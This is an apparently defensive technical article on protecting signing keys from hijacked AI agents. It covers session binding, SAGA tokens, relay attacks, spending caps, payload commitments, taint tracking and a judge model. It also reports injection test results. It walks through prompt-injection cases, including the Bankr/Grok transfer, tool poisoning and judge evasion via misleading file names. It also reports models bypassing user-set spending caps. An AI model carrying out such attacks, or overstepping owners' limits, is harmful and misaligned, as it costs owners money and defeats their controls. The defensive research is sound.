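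| Signature to recipient | Which service should accept the signature | A test server forwards a signed request to the live service, which pays out a real refund |

Bu (2026) makes a similar separation in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*. In an earlier version of the draft, Bu notes that a session identifier doesn't by itself prove that anyone delegated authority to the session.

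### A session name supplied by the caller

Suppose a software company runs support agents for two customers, a bakery and a bicycle shop. One signer holds a key for each. The bakery's session, `s-17`, may refund up to 50 dollars per order, and the bicycle shop's session, `s-42`, may refund up to 500. An email hijacks the bakery's agent, and its runtime sends the signer this request:

```
{
  "session": "s-42",
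  "capability": "issue_refund",
  "order": "B-8830",
  "amount": 450,
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

If the signer accepts the `session` field without verifying it, it looks up `s-42`, finds a limit of 500 dollars and signs with the bicycle shop's key. It has checked the limit for the wrong session. The bicycle shop's payment service accepts the valid signature, and the signer's log attributes the request to the bicycle shop's agent. The signer has become a confused deputy, a component tricked into using its authority for someone not entitled to it.

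A long random session name would be harder to guess, but it would be a bearer secret, so anyone who found it in a log could use it.

It is safer for the signer to identify the session by the connection a request arrives on. When the company starts each agent, it gives the runtime its own authenticated connection to the signer, such as one with its own client certificate or a socket that only one virtual machine can open. The signer keeps a table that links each connection to one session, and each session to its key and limits. The 450-dollar request then arrives on the bakery's connection, so the signer applies the 50-dollar limit and refuses. It can ignore the `session` field, or treat a mismatch between that field and the connection as a sign of a bug or an attack.

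This works only if each connection belongs to one session. If both agents reach the signer through a shared gateway, every request arrives on the gateway's connection, and the signer has to rely on the gateway to identify the calling agent. If several sessions share a runtime, malicious code in it can send requests on any of their connections.

Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, raise the same problem. De Campos and Engida treat a sub-agent as part of its parent, with the same credentials and capabilities. A sub-agent started only to summarize web pages can therefore request a refund if its parent is allowed to issue refunds.

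### How SAGA sets up a session

SAGA is a protocol for controlling which AI agents may contact one another, and for how long. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, designed it for tasks such as two people's calendar agents arranging a meeting. Sambrook and Sovio adapted it for an agent that contacts a signer. With the signer as the receiving side, the steps are:

1. The owner registers the signer with a central service, the Provider, and uploads a batch of public one-time keys. The signer keeps the private halves. The owner also uploads a contact policy, which lists the agents that may call the signer and how many one-time keys each may use.
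2. The runtime asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks the policy, gives the runtime one public one-time key and deducts it from the runtime's allowance.
3. The runtime opens an encrypted connection to the signer, and each side checks the other's certificate. The runtime sends the one-time key and the Provider's signed statement that the agent is registered.
4. The two sides compute a shared secret.
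5. The signer creates a session token, encrypts it with a key derived from the secret, stores it and sends it to the runtime.
6. The runtime attaches the token to each request. The signer checks that it issued the token to this caller, that the token hasn't expired and that the caller has requests left.

Step 4 uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties compute the same secret without sending it. With *g* = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23, as in the split-key example, the calculation is:

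| | Runtime | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | 3 | 6 (one-time) |
| Public key | 2^3 = 8 | 2^6 = 18 |
| Shared secret | 18^3 = 13 | 8^6 = 13 |

Both get 13 because each computes 2^(3 × 6). With realistically large numbers, someone who sees both public keys can't feasibly find the secret. The runtime keeps a long-term key pair, but the signer uses a new key for each session, so every session has a different secret. The signer also rejects any one-time key it has already used, so an attacker can't replay an old exchange to open another session.

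The contact policy limits how much an agent can request in total. An example policy from Syros and colleagues allots 15 one-time keys to a particular calendar agent. If each token allowed 10 requests, that agent could make at most 150 requests before its allowance ran out. Allowing more requests per token would mean fewer trips to the Provider, but a hijacked agent could do more with each token.

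SAGA depends on an honest Provider. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may watch who contacts whom. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) says that the Provider both serves as the registry and enforces contact policies. A dishonest Provider could therefore give one-time keys to an agent that the owner has blocked.

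In SAGA, the Provider couldn't compute the secrets of existing sessions, because it has only public keys. Sambrook and Sovio's adaptation is less clear, because one passage has the runtime perform the key exchange with the Provider. An implementation should leave the Provider out of the exchange, as SAGA does, or the Provider could learn every session's secret.

### What the session token contains

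A SAGA token contains a random number, the issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests and the caller's public key. Sambrook and Sovio add the agent's permitted scope and the user's original request. A simplified token might look like this, with the limits from their experiments:

```
{
  "agent": "contract-assistant",
  "scope": ["mcp.keystore.read", "mcp.keystore.sign"],
  "quota": 15,
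  "expires_in_seconds": 300,
  "user_request": "Sign contract.txt"
}
```

This session allows up to 15 signatures and lasts five minutes. Sambrook and Sovio start a new session for each message from the user. The program that launches the agent records the user's exact words before the agent reads any outside text, and the signer rejects later attempts to change them. A later check can compare what the agent wants signed with what the user asked for.

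The encryption also lets the signer detect tampering, so it rejects a token if anyone without the session key changes even one byte. None of the 80 direct attacks that Sambrook and Sovio made on this session layer succeeded.

However, the encryption doesn't stop the runtime from making its own token. The runtime took part in the key exchange, so it has the same key as the signer and could encrypt a token with a quota of 15,000. The signer therefore shouldn't trust a limit just because the token decrypts correctly. In SAGA the receiving side stores each token it issues, so a signer can compare the token it receives with its stored copy, or read the limits from that copy.

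An attacker might copy the token and the runtime's private keys to another machine, as in the threat model of Syros and colleagues. The signer can't then easily distinguish the copy from the original, but both draw on the same quota and stop working at the same time.

### When a session ends

Five minutes may be enough for signing one contract, but a support agent may work all day. De Campos and Engida give each agent three clocks, whose lengths the service chooses. Their example uses these values:

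| Clock | Length | Starts at | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session TTL ("time to live") | 30 minutes | The last request | The agent expires but can be reactivated |
| Maximum lifetime | 24 hours | The last activation | The agent expires but can be reactivated |
| Absolute lifetime | 7 days | The agent's creation | The service revokes the agent permanently |

Suppose the bakery's agent becomes active at 9:00 on Monday, as soon as it registers, and makes its last request at 11:10. It expires at 11:40. If the client reactivates it at 14:00, the 30-minute and 24-hour clocks restart, so it can work until 14:00 on Tuesday at the latest without another reactivation. The seven-day clock doesn't restart, so the service revokes the agent at 9:00 the following Monday, and the client has to register a new one.

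The 30-minute idle limit closes abandoned sessions. It does little against a hijacked agent, which can keep its session open by making one request every 29 minutes. The 24-hour limit ends that session no matter how active the agent is.

Reactivation is meant to be a security check, so the agent returns to its baseline capabilities and has to request any extra ones again. But a service can approve some capabilities by default for every agent on a host. If the bakery's payment service includes `issue_refund` among these, a reactivated agent may regain it without a person reviewing it. The service can also set an expiry time for a single capability, such as allowing refunds for only one hour of a day-long session.

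Revocation ends an agent permanently. The owner, an administrator or the host can revoke an agent, and the agent can ask the client to revoke it. Revoking a host also revokes all its agents. The service checks an agent's status with each request, so it rejects tokens that the client signed before the revocation. A separate service that checks tokens itself may have older status information. De Campos and Engida require revocation to take effect within a bounded time, though not necessarily immediately.

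SAGA has a similar gap. When an owner blocks an agent by changing the contact policy, the Provider stops giving that agent one-time keys. But the Provider isn't involved in later requests, so a token the agent already has may keep working until it expires or reaches its quota. An owner who discovers a hijacked session should therefore close it at the signer first. This stops new signatures for every service at once but doesn't cancel signatures the runtime has already received.

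Ganesan proposes to automate part of this. His signer listens for notices from the organization's identity provider, the system that manages its logins. When the identity provider revokes access, the signer destroys the corresponding keys.

### Preventing replay and relay

A signature also has to be fresh, and there are two common ways to show this. The service can send a single-use challenge for the signer to include in the signed text, like the server nonce in DPoP, but this adds a message to each exchange. Or the signer can include a counter that increases with every signature, so the service only has to remember the last value. But if signature 58 arrives before signature 57, the service will reject 57 even though it is genuine.

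A challenge alone doesn't stop a relay attack. Suppose an injected instruction sends the bakery's agent to `attacker.example`. The attacker's server contacts the bakery's payment service, receives the challenge `7f3a`, and passes it to the agent as its own. If the agent's signature covers only `7f3a`, the attacker can forward the signature to the payment service and impersonate the agent.

The signed text therefore has to name the recipient, as the `aud` field does in the Agent Auth Protocol. The real service would then reject a signature that names `attacker.example`. But, as with `sign_jwt`, this protection fails if a hijacked runtime can choose the name.

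### Taking the destination from the live connection

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator avoids this by not letting the model specify the recipient. The design borrows from passkeys, the keys people use to log in to websites without a password. With a passkey, the browser gives the signing device the site's address. A person who falls for a fake site can't log in there with the real site's passkey, because the device has no key for the fake address.

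In Ganesan's design, the agent is the process the model drives and everything that process starts, all untrusted. A separate program launches the agent and owns its network connections. He calls this program the "agent runtime", but "harness" is a clearer name because the program has a trusted role. The signer, which he calls the authenticator, is a daemon with its own privileges. It keeps a separate key in secure hardware for each combination of agent and service.

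To log in to a service, these components do the following:

1. The agent asks to perform an action.
2. The harness reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection.
3. The service sends a challenge.
4. The authenticator checks that the agent's mandate, a set of limits signed by a person, allows this service and action. It then signs a record called AgentData.
5. The service checks the record and issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key with DPoP.

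A simplified AgentData record might look like this:

```
{
  "service": "pay.example",
  "origin": "https://api.pay.example",
  "challenge": "7f3a",
  "credential": "bakery-support-key",
  "mandate_hash": "c81e...",
  "assurance_level": "AL2",
  "counter": 58,
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "mb": true,
  "ha": false
}
```

The harness supplies the `service` and `origin` fields. `mb` means the action is within the mandate, and `ha` means a person approved this particular action. In the relay attack above, the harness would report `attacker.example`. The authenticator has no key for that address, so it wouldn't sign. If the attacker got a signature for another address, the payment service would reject it because the origin would be wrong.

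The harness is the weak point because the authenticator has no direct view of the connection and must rely on the address the harness reports. Relying on that address is enough against prompt injection, which changes only the model's requests, but may not be enough against a malicious package that runs under the same user account and can modify the harness. Ganesan puts the authenticator in its own privilege domain but does not say the same of the harness. An owner would probably need to isolate both from the agent.

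The address also doesn't distinguish between customers or projects at the same service. Ganesan describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server in which a malicious issue made an agent read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. Everything happened on GitHub, so origin binding would not have stopped it. Ganesan relies on the mandate to restrict the agent to named repositories.

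The counter could also lock the agent out, because the service would treat the key as a clone if two genuine logins arrived in the wrong order.

This design has a single author, Ganesan, and no implementation yet. His security analysis is informal, but he plans to model the protocol in a verification tool and prove properties such as origin binding.

### How ssh-agent checks the destination

OpenSSH has shipped destination checks since version 8.9. Before that, ssh-agent couldn't restrict which servers a malicious machine logged in to through forwarded access. Miller explains in *SSH agent restriction* that even the optional confirmation window couldn't show which server the user was about to log in to.

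A user can now limit a key when loading it:

```
ssh-add -h "deploy@build.example" ~/.ssh/agent_key
```

ssh-agent will then use this key only to log in to `build.example` as the user `deploy`, and only directly from the user's own machine. It enforces this in four steps:

1. When the SSH program connects to a server, the two sides derive a session identifier. The server signs the identifier with its host key, the key that identifies the server.
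2. The SSH program passes the host's public key, the identifier and the signature to ssh-agent in a message named `session-bind@openssh.com`. ssh-agent checks the signature and remembers the binding until that connection to it closes. According to OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, it refuses an identifier that it has already recorded.
3. The SSH program asks ssh-agent to sign a login request, which contains the session identifier and the user name. On forwarded connections, it must also contain the server's host key.
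4. ssh-agent reads the request, compares it with the binding and the key's permitted destinations, and signs only if they match.

ssh-agent thus has better evidence of the destination than Ganesan's authenticator, because the server itself has signed the session identifier. The evidence about intermediate machines is weaker. Miller notes that a malicious machine on the route can replay old binding messages to make the route look longer than it is, though it can't forge the final destination.

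The restrictions also fail safely because Miller's base protocol requires an older ssh-agent to refuse to load a key with a restriction it doesn't recognize.

For AI agents, though, the extension mainly ties a signature to its recipient. Its "session" is an SSH connection, so it doesn't identify which conversation a request came from, or which of two AI agents under the same user account sent it.

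The restrictions also work only for logins, because ssh-agent has to find the destination in the text it signs. A Git commit doesn't name one, so ssh-agent won't sign a commit with a restricted key.

### What the receiving service should check

ssh-agent checks the destination before it signs. The service has to make its own checks before it acts, because every part of a request can be valid and still belong to a different customer or task. Okutomi (2026), in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, calls this failure "context diversion". The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, and it is not a standard.

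Okutomi's main rule is to separate observed values, which arrive with the request, from expected values, which the service already has. Suppose a request to the bakery's payment account carries a genuine credential for the bicycle shop. The service must get the expected customer, the bakery, from its own settings. If it instead reads the customer's name from the credential and then checks the credential against that name, the check will always succeed.

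The draft divides the decision into eight parts:

| Label | What the service checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The live connection and who is at the other end | An attacker sits between the agent and the service |
| D1 | Attestation, if the service requires it | The evidence is fake or out of date |
| D2 | That the credentials and proof belong to this connection | An attacker copied them from another connection |
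| D3 | The service and customer | The bicycle shop's credential reaches the bakery's account |
| D4 | The agent | Another agent on the same machine is calling |
| D5 | The task | The permission was for yesterday's refund |
| D6 | The target and operation | The request is for a different order |
| D7 | The permissions | The agent asks for more than it may do |

For D2, the draft uses a TLS exporter, a function that lets both ends of an encrypted connection derive the same secret value. The agent signs a proof that includes a hash of this value and hashes covering its credential, the task, the target and a fresh random number from the service. An attacker who copies the proof to another connection can't use it, because that connection gives a different value.

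This is harder to arrange with a separate signer. If the runtime opens the connection, the signer can't compute the exporter value and has to accept whatever value the runtime supplies. A hijacked runtime could supply the value from a connection that the attacker opened elsewhere. The protection is therefore stronger if the signer opens the connection itself, as in a design like `execute_capability`. The direct method also fails if a gateway decrypts traffic before it reaches the service, and Okutomi leaves that case to a separate specification.

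One session may use many connections, however, and a successful check covers only one of them. If the agent reconnects, the service has to repeat the check and needs separate evidence that the same session is continuing. The July 2 version of the draft was titled *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026), and the July 30 version replaced "session-bound" with "channel-bound". The draft also leaves message formats to other documents, so two products that follow it might not work together.

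### What a bound request doesn't prove

Suppose the bakery's hijacked agent stops naming other sessions and requests a 40-dollar refund from its own session. The request arrives on the right connection, it is below the 50-dollar limit, and the signature names the right payment service and includes a fresh challenge. All three bindings hold, but the agent is making the request only because it is following instructions in an email.

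The signer can't detect this from the session, because the agent's connection, keys and token are the same before and after it reads the email. Okutomi's draft requires the service to record that accepting an agent doesn't prove its action is correct.

Storing the user's original words in the token lets the signer compare them with the signing request, but this helps only if the words are specific. "Sign contract.txt" rules out other files, while "Process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing", an example from Sambrook and Sovio, rules out very little. If the user pastes in a stranger's email that contains an attack, the token will also record the attacker's instructions as part of the user's request.

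## What can a hijacked agent still get signed?

The attacker who hijacked the bakery's agent never had the signing key and didn't need it, because the agent was allowed to request refunds. This is the confused deputy problem again, even though the signer identified the session correctly.

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file that users couldn't change. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. When one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, regardless of which user made the request.

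Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of successful attack. Extraction means obtaining a secret, or something derived from it, that gives reusable authority. Misuse means getting a service to perform an operation the user didn't explicitly authorize. A separate signer prevents extraction of the key, but whether it prevents misuse depends on what it checks.

### The Bankr transfer of May 2026

Bankr is a service that trades and sends cryptocurrency on instructions that people post on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, the AI assistant on X, had one of these wallets. On May 4, an attacker got Bankr's bot to send them 3 billion DRB tokens from it without ever accessing a private key. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at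 the time at roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

The attacker reportedly posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and replied with the result, a plain-English instruction telling Bankr's bot to send the tokens. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner, which was correct in the sense that the reply came from Grok's account.

Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, says the bot obeyed because a block on replies from Grok was missing after Bankr rewrote its agent. An earlier version had ignored all of Grok's replies, to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The use of Morse code is less certain, because the original post is gone and CryptoSlate couldn't review it. The developer says 80% of the money came back.

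Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to existing controls, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on X replies, which would have prevented the transfer. Another control restricts which network addresses can use an API key, but it wouldn't have helped because the command arrived as a post. A list of approved recipients would probably have been the most reliable defense, since it works whatever the text says and whoever posts it.

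### Theft and misuse compared

| | Stolen key | Misused signer |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until every verifier rejects the key, which never happens for an ordinary blockchain account | Until the owner closes the session, plus the life of any signatures already issued |
| Place | Any computer | The agent's connection to the signer |
| Volume | Anything the key can authorize | Whatever the signer's rules allow |
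| Visibility | Nothing in the signer's log, but unexplained activity at the service | Every request in the signer's log, but each may look ordinary |

Misuse is less harmful than theft only if the signer has good rules and enforces them. On October 29, 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. The money was in hot wallets, which stay online so that the exchange can pay withdrawals. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) reports that the analytics firm TRM Labs concluded that Binance's own signing system had signed the transfers for the attackers, although it was supposed to check each request against the exchange's policies first.

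The cause isn't settled. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, says that nobody stole the keys, while Binance's first statement said only that there was no sign of a leak. Binance has promised a full report. The case doesn't appear to involve an AI agent, but like an agent's signer, this one paid out around the clock without a person approving each transfer. The main wallet had already processed more than 31 million transactions.

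### Signatures that outlast the attacker's access

Closing a hijacked session doesn't cancel the signatures the attacker already has. A verifier that checks only the signature can't detect that the session has ended.

How long a signature remains useful depends on what the signer signed. The signed refund request in the earlier example expires after 60 seconds. A signature on a software release often has no expiry date, because users may need to check it years later. A signed Ethereum payment doesn't expire either. It contains a sequence number, and the network can accept the payment as long as the account hasn't used that number. An attacker could get a payment signed on Monday and submit it on Friday. To cancel it, the owner has to use the number first in another transaction.

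Some signatures also let the attacker withdraw tokens later. Many Ethereum tokens let an owner approve another address to withdraw up to a set amount. The approval itself moves no money, so a signer that checks only outgoing payments would count it as zero dollars. The attacker could then withdraw the tokens weeks later without another signature from the wallet. A signer should count such an approval as a payment of the full approved amount, or refuse to sign it.

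After a hijacking, the owner should use the signer's log to list everything the agent got signed, then cancel what they can at each service.

### How much a spending limit can save

Suppose an agent pays suppliers from a wallet that holds 50,000 dollars. The signer allows 200 dollars per payment and 1,000 dollars per calendar day. An attacker hijacks the agent at 18:00 on Monday, and the owner notices at 18:00 on Thursday, 72 hours later.

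The attack touches four calendar days, because it includes part of Monday and part of Thursday. On each day, the attacker can make five payments of 200 dollars:

4 days × 5 payments × 200 dollars = 4,000 dollars

That is 8% of the wallet. With a stolen key, the attacker could take all 50,000 dollars in one transaction.

An attack that lasts *T* hours can touch at most ⌈*T*/24⌉ + 1 calendar days, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If *D* is the daily limit and *B* is the wallet's balance, the largest possible loss is:

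min(*B*, *D* × (⌈*T*/24⌉ + 1))

Even a two-minute attack can cost 2,000 dollars if it begins at 23:59, because the limit resets at midnight. A rolling 24-hour limit would prevent this and reduce the loss from the 72-hour attack to 3,000 dollars.

These figures assume that the attacker uses the full limit. If the agent normally spends 700 dollars a day, the attacker can take only 300 before genuine payments start to fail, which might alert the owner. A patient attacker would take less and continue for longer. At 1,000 dollars a day, the wallet would be empty after 50 days, so a limit only delays the loss if nobody reviews the payments.

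### Requests the signer can read

The signer can enforce a 200-dollar limit only if the runtime sends structured fields, such as the recipient, amount and currency, instead of a bare hash. The signer should then build the message itself from those fields, so that the runtime can't submit one amount for checking and get another signed.

The signer and the service must also interpret the message in the same way. Suppose a hijacked runtime sends this refund request:

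```
{"order":"1182","amount":40,"amount":400}
```

When a request contains two `amount` fields, some programs use the first and others use the last. If the signer checks an `amount` of 40 and then signs the original text, the service may use the other value and pay 400. The signer can avoid this by rejecting duplicate fields and building a new message from the values it checked. It must also know which units the service uses, because many payment services count in cents.

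Some requests are difficult to interpret even when the signer has all the data. For example, the effect of a transaction that calls a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) depends on the contract's code. MetaMask suggests that the signer simulate the transaction and sign only if the result looks safe. This can catch a call that would empty the wallet, but the real result may differ if the contract's data changes after the simulation.

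Reading a request doesn't make it legitimate. A clear request to pay 200 dollars to the attacker passes unless another rule forbids it.

### Allowlists of recipients and actions

An allowlist specifies what the signer may sign, and the signer refuses everything else. In the design by Sambrook and Sovio, the operator registers each agent's permitted tools and argument types before the agent starts. For wallets, MetaMask suggests listing permitted contracts, methods and tokens. A list of recipients stops payments to unlisted wallets. A list of repositories can stop an attack Yu and colleagues describe, in which an injected README file makes a coding agent push code to a public repository.

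A hijacked agent can still get a harmful transaction signed if it involves a permitted recipient. The shop can't list every future customer, and the attacker may be a customer. The signer could limit refunds to the card that paid for the order, as long as it looks up the card in the shop's records instead of relying on the runtime. An attacker with a real order could then get a refund they weren't owed, but they couldn't redirect another customer's refund.

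A permitted recipient may also pass the money on. Contracts that exchange one token for another often let the caller choose the address that receives the new tokens. If the signer checks only the contract's address, a hijacked agent can use an approved exchange to send tokens to the attacker. The signer therefore has to check the final recipient against the allowlist too.

### Caps and quotas

A cap limits the value of what an agent can get signed, while a quota limits the number of signatures. MetaMask also recommends a frequency limit, which slows a burst of requests. None of these requires the signer to decide whether a request is legitimate.

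A cap on each payment stops one large loss but allows many small ones, so the signer also needs a cap on the total. A limit on the number of signatures offers less protection when some signatures are worth much more than others. Sambrook and Sovio's limit of 15 signatures per session would stop an agent from signing thousands of documents, but a single signature on the wrong contract could cause serious harm.

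The agent must not be able to change the limits, so the spending cap belongs in the signer's settings. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models and that, under certain conditions, nine of them lifted spending caps by bypassing policies the user had set.

The signer also has to track spending correctly. Suppose the agent has spent $800 of its $1,000 limit, and two requests for $200 each arrive at the same moment. If the signer checks both before it updates the total, it will approve both and exceed the limit. It should check and update the total in one indivisible step. It should also count each payment when it signs it. If it waited until the payment went through, an attacker could collect many signed payments before the total changed.

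Enforcing a dollar cap on tokens requires knowing their price. If the runtime supplies that price, a hijacked agent can get around the cap by claiming that a valuable token is worth almost nothing.

### Memory of earlier signatures

Some requests are harmful only because of what the signer signed earlier. Web3Signer, the remote signer for Ethereum validators, records earlier signatures in a slashing database, named after the penalty for signing conflicting messages. According to Web3Signer's documentation, several copies of the program can load the same key, and the database uses locks so that only one can sign.

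The shop's signer could use a similar record to refuse a second refund for order 1182. A hijacked agent could still request one undeserved refund for every order that month. It could also request a 1-dollar refund on an order so that the signer later refuses the genuine one.

Ethereum's rules specify which messages conflict, but business rules are often less clear. Two 200-dollar payments to the same supplier may be a mistake or may cover two deliveries. An invoice number would help the signer tell the difference, but if the number comes from the agent, an attacker who controls it can make up a new one for each payment.

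### Payload commitments

A payload commitment lets the owner approve exact content before the agent reads anything that could contain an injection. It works as follows:

1. The owner chooses the content, such as a finished contract.
2. A trusted program outside the runtime computes the content's hash and registers it with the signer.
3. The agent starts work and may read untrusted text.
4. When the agent requests a signature, the signer hashes the content it received and compares the result with the registered hash.
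5. If the hashes differ, the signer refuses.

The check stops any substitution, however convincing the injected instructions or the replacement document. In Sambrook and Sovio's design, the agent can't access the tool that registers the hash. Each session has only one commitment at a time, and a new one replaces the last, because an old entry would give an attacker another document to substitute.

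The content has to exist in advance because a hash covers its exact bytes. Sambrook and Sovio give two coding tasks as examples. In one, the owner has already reviewed a patch and wants the agent to apply and commit it unchanged, so the trusted program can hash it beforehand. In the other, the agent has to find and fix a bug, and the fix doesn't exist until the agent has read the repository, which may contain an injection. A hash computed after that would only record what the agent wrote, even if an attacker had influenced it. For tasks like this, their signer asks a person by default.

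Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same principle for payments, by committing to the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This works if the owner has already agreed to pay a known supplier 180 dollars, but not if the owner needs the invoice to learn the price. The owner could instead commit to the supplier and a maximum of 200 dollars, but a hijacked agent could then pay that supplier any amount up to 200.

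A matching hash also doesn't show that a request is new. If an agent gets the same 180-dollar payment signed twice, the supplier may receive 360 dollars. The commitment should expire after one signature or include a unique payment number that the service accepts only once.

Sambrook and Sovio's prototype also doesn't sign the complete Git commit object. It leaves out the parent, the earlier commit that the new one builds on. A hijacked agent might therefore place the approved version of the files on top of newer work, undoing that work. A signer that produces ordinary Git signatures should check the parent separately.

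### Marking sessions that have read outside content

When the owner can't commit to exact content, the signer can at least track whether a session has read outside text, which is known as taint tracking. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, the agent downloads web pages through its `fetch_url` tool, which marks the session before returning the page. The agent can't remove the mark, and from then on the signer signs nothing for that session without a person's approval.

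This stops a web page from leading directly to an automatic signature. But the mark shows only that the session has read outside text, so a harmless page triggers it just as an attack would. An agent that answers customer emails would be marked almost immediately, and every signature would then need approval.

The mark can also miss untrusted text. Sambrook and Sovio's system doesn't mark a session when the agent reads a local file, because they assume the owner controls the folders the agent can read. That assumption is weak for a coding agent, because a repository on a developer's laptop often contains README files and dependencies written by strangers. An inbox saved as a file also contains strangers' emails. The owner can mark such sessions in advance but has to remember to do it.

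An agent that can write files can also save text from a web page to a file and read it back as unmarked local content, which Sambrook and Sovio call taint laundering. Their prototype avoids this by giving the agent no tool for writing files. A coding agent that fixes bugs needs such a tool, so its files would have to carry the mark too.

### A second model as judge

The other checks follow fixed rules, but a second language model can judge more flexibly whether a request fits the user's task. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, this judge receives the user's original words, any marks on the session and a short description of the action. The description includes the tool, the key, the file name, the file's size and the start of its hash. It omits the document's text and any explanation from the agent, so an injected paragraph can't reach the judge directly.

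The judge can approve the request, block it or mark it as uncertain, in which case a person decides. If the user asked the agent to sign `contract.txt` and the agent requests a signature on `budget_leak.txt`, the judge will probably block the request.

But the agent chooses the file name, and an attacker can influence that choice. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, the judge never blocked a substitute named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. The judge also has little to compare when the user's request doesn't name a document.

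The judge also can't detect a changed price inside `contract.txt`, because it doesn't see the document. Showing it the document would let it check the price, but an attacker could then put instructions for the judge in the text. Sambrook and Sovio don't rely on the judge for their security guarantee. They use it mainly to reject obvious mismatches before they reach a person.

### Harm that every rule permits

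Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a slow checkout page. The agent may have up to 15 commits signed per session, all in the shop's website repository. A comment in a dependency contains a prompt injection telling the agent to add a line that sends customers' details to another server. The agent fixes the page, adds the line, disguised as error reporting, and requests a signature.

The signer can read the request, and the repository is on the allowlist. The commit is the agent's third, which is within the quota, and it doesn't conflict with an earlier one. The developer couldn't register a hash because the fix didn't exist yet. The session has no mark because the injection was in a local file. If the judge is given only the repository and the message "Fix slow checkout", nothing indicates a problem. The signer then signs the commit, unless it requires a person's approval when no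 hash is registered.

A hijacked agent could also order $200 worth of goods that nobody needs from an approved supplier, or refund a real customer who isn't owed anything. Stricter rules on amounts or recipients would also block genuine orders and refunds, because the signer doesn't have the facts needed to tell them apart from improper ones.

Code review and automated tests have a better chance of finding the extra line in the commit, because they examine the change itself. The shop should run them outside the agent's control and not treat a valid signature as evidence that the code is safe. It could also restrict the agent to a branch that isn't deployed automatically. The agent could still get the bad commit signed, but the line wouldn't reach the live website until someone merged it.

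## How did such a signer hold up under attack in tests?

In August 2026, Sambrook and Sovio, who work at a Huawei security lab in Helsinki, attacked their own signer and counted how often a hijacked agent got the wrong thing signed. The signer has five layers: registration of the agent, the SAGA session, fixed rules, the judge model, and the hardware that holds the key. The fixed rules cover permitted tools, the quota, the payload commitment and the mark for outside text. Most of the tests used a program called SoftHSM in place of the hardware.

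### The injection test and its two baselines

The main test used three models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In each trial, the user asked the agent to sign a contract, and something the agent read contained an injection. The injection's wording came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and posed as an important message from the user. It told the agent to do one of four things:

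- sign `budget_leak.txt`
- sign `contract_poisoned.txt`
- sign `email_injection.txt` before starting the user's task
- read `private_key.pem` and print it

Three versions of the user's task brought the total to 12 scenarios. Sambrook and Sovio ran each scenario four times per model with the protection on and four times with it off, for 144 trials in each condition. In both conditions, they told the models to follow every instruction without refusing, so that any protection would come from the signer.

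With the protection off, 18.1% of the attacks succeeded, but this figure combines two different setups. In attacks aimed at the three signing goals, the agent could use the signer, but the session layer, the rules and the judge were off. In attacks aimed at key theft, there was no signer, and the agent could open the key file directly.

| Attack | Setup with protection off | Successes with protection off | Successes with all layers on |
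|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute document | Signer without checks | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Sign another document first | Signer without checks | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Print the private key | Readable key file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The first two rows show the results for a signer that only keeps the key away from the agent. Attackers still got a wrong signature in 18 of 108 trials, or about 17%. The last row shows how often the models printed a key they could read. With all layers on, this had to be zero because there was no key file to open.

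The other two zeros came from the payload commitment, since a trusted program had registered the correct contract before each trial.

The 17% is a poor predictor of how other models would behave. Qwen signed a substitute in 11 of 24 trials but never printed the key, while DeepSeek signed a substitute in 1 of 24 and printed the key in 6 of 12. Results for the same model also varied by hosting company. Against gpt-oss-120b, 14.6% of attacks succeeded in the main test and 21.7% in an earlier run at a different company. Only 1 of 48 attacks succeeded against a fourth model, Minimax-M27, and Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the totals because its own refusals would have hidden the signer's effect.

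### Attacks through tool descriptions

An MCP server gives the agent a description of each tool it offers, and the model reads these descriptions as part of its input. In a tool poisoning attack, a malicious server hides instructions in them.

Sambrook and Sovio first tried attacks from MCPTox, a public collection that targets tools for files, web pages and email. Each of the three models complied in 22 to 29 of 60 trials. When they rewrote the same attacks for signing tools, the attacks worked in only 5 of 96 trials, so they wrote three of their own. With the checks off, these made gpt-oss sign the wrong file in 9 of 9 trials and DeepSeek in 8 of 9, but Qwen in none.

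With a commitment registered, none of the 27 trials produced a wrong signature. The commitment check worked the same way whether the instruction came from an email or a tool description.

### How the judge failed

To measure the judge on its own, Sambrook and Sovio turned off the commitment check and the rule that sends uncommitted requests to a person. The user asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, and a poisoned tool description steered the agent to a different file. Sambrook and Sovio ran 30 trials with each model, gpt-oss and DeepSeek.

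| Name of the substitute file | Wrong signatures without the judge | Wrong signatures with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| `appendix_b.txt` | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

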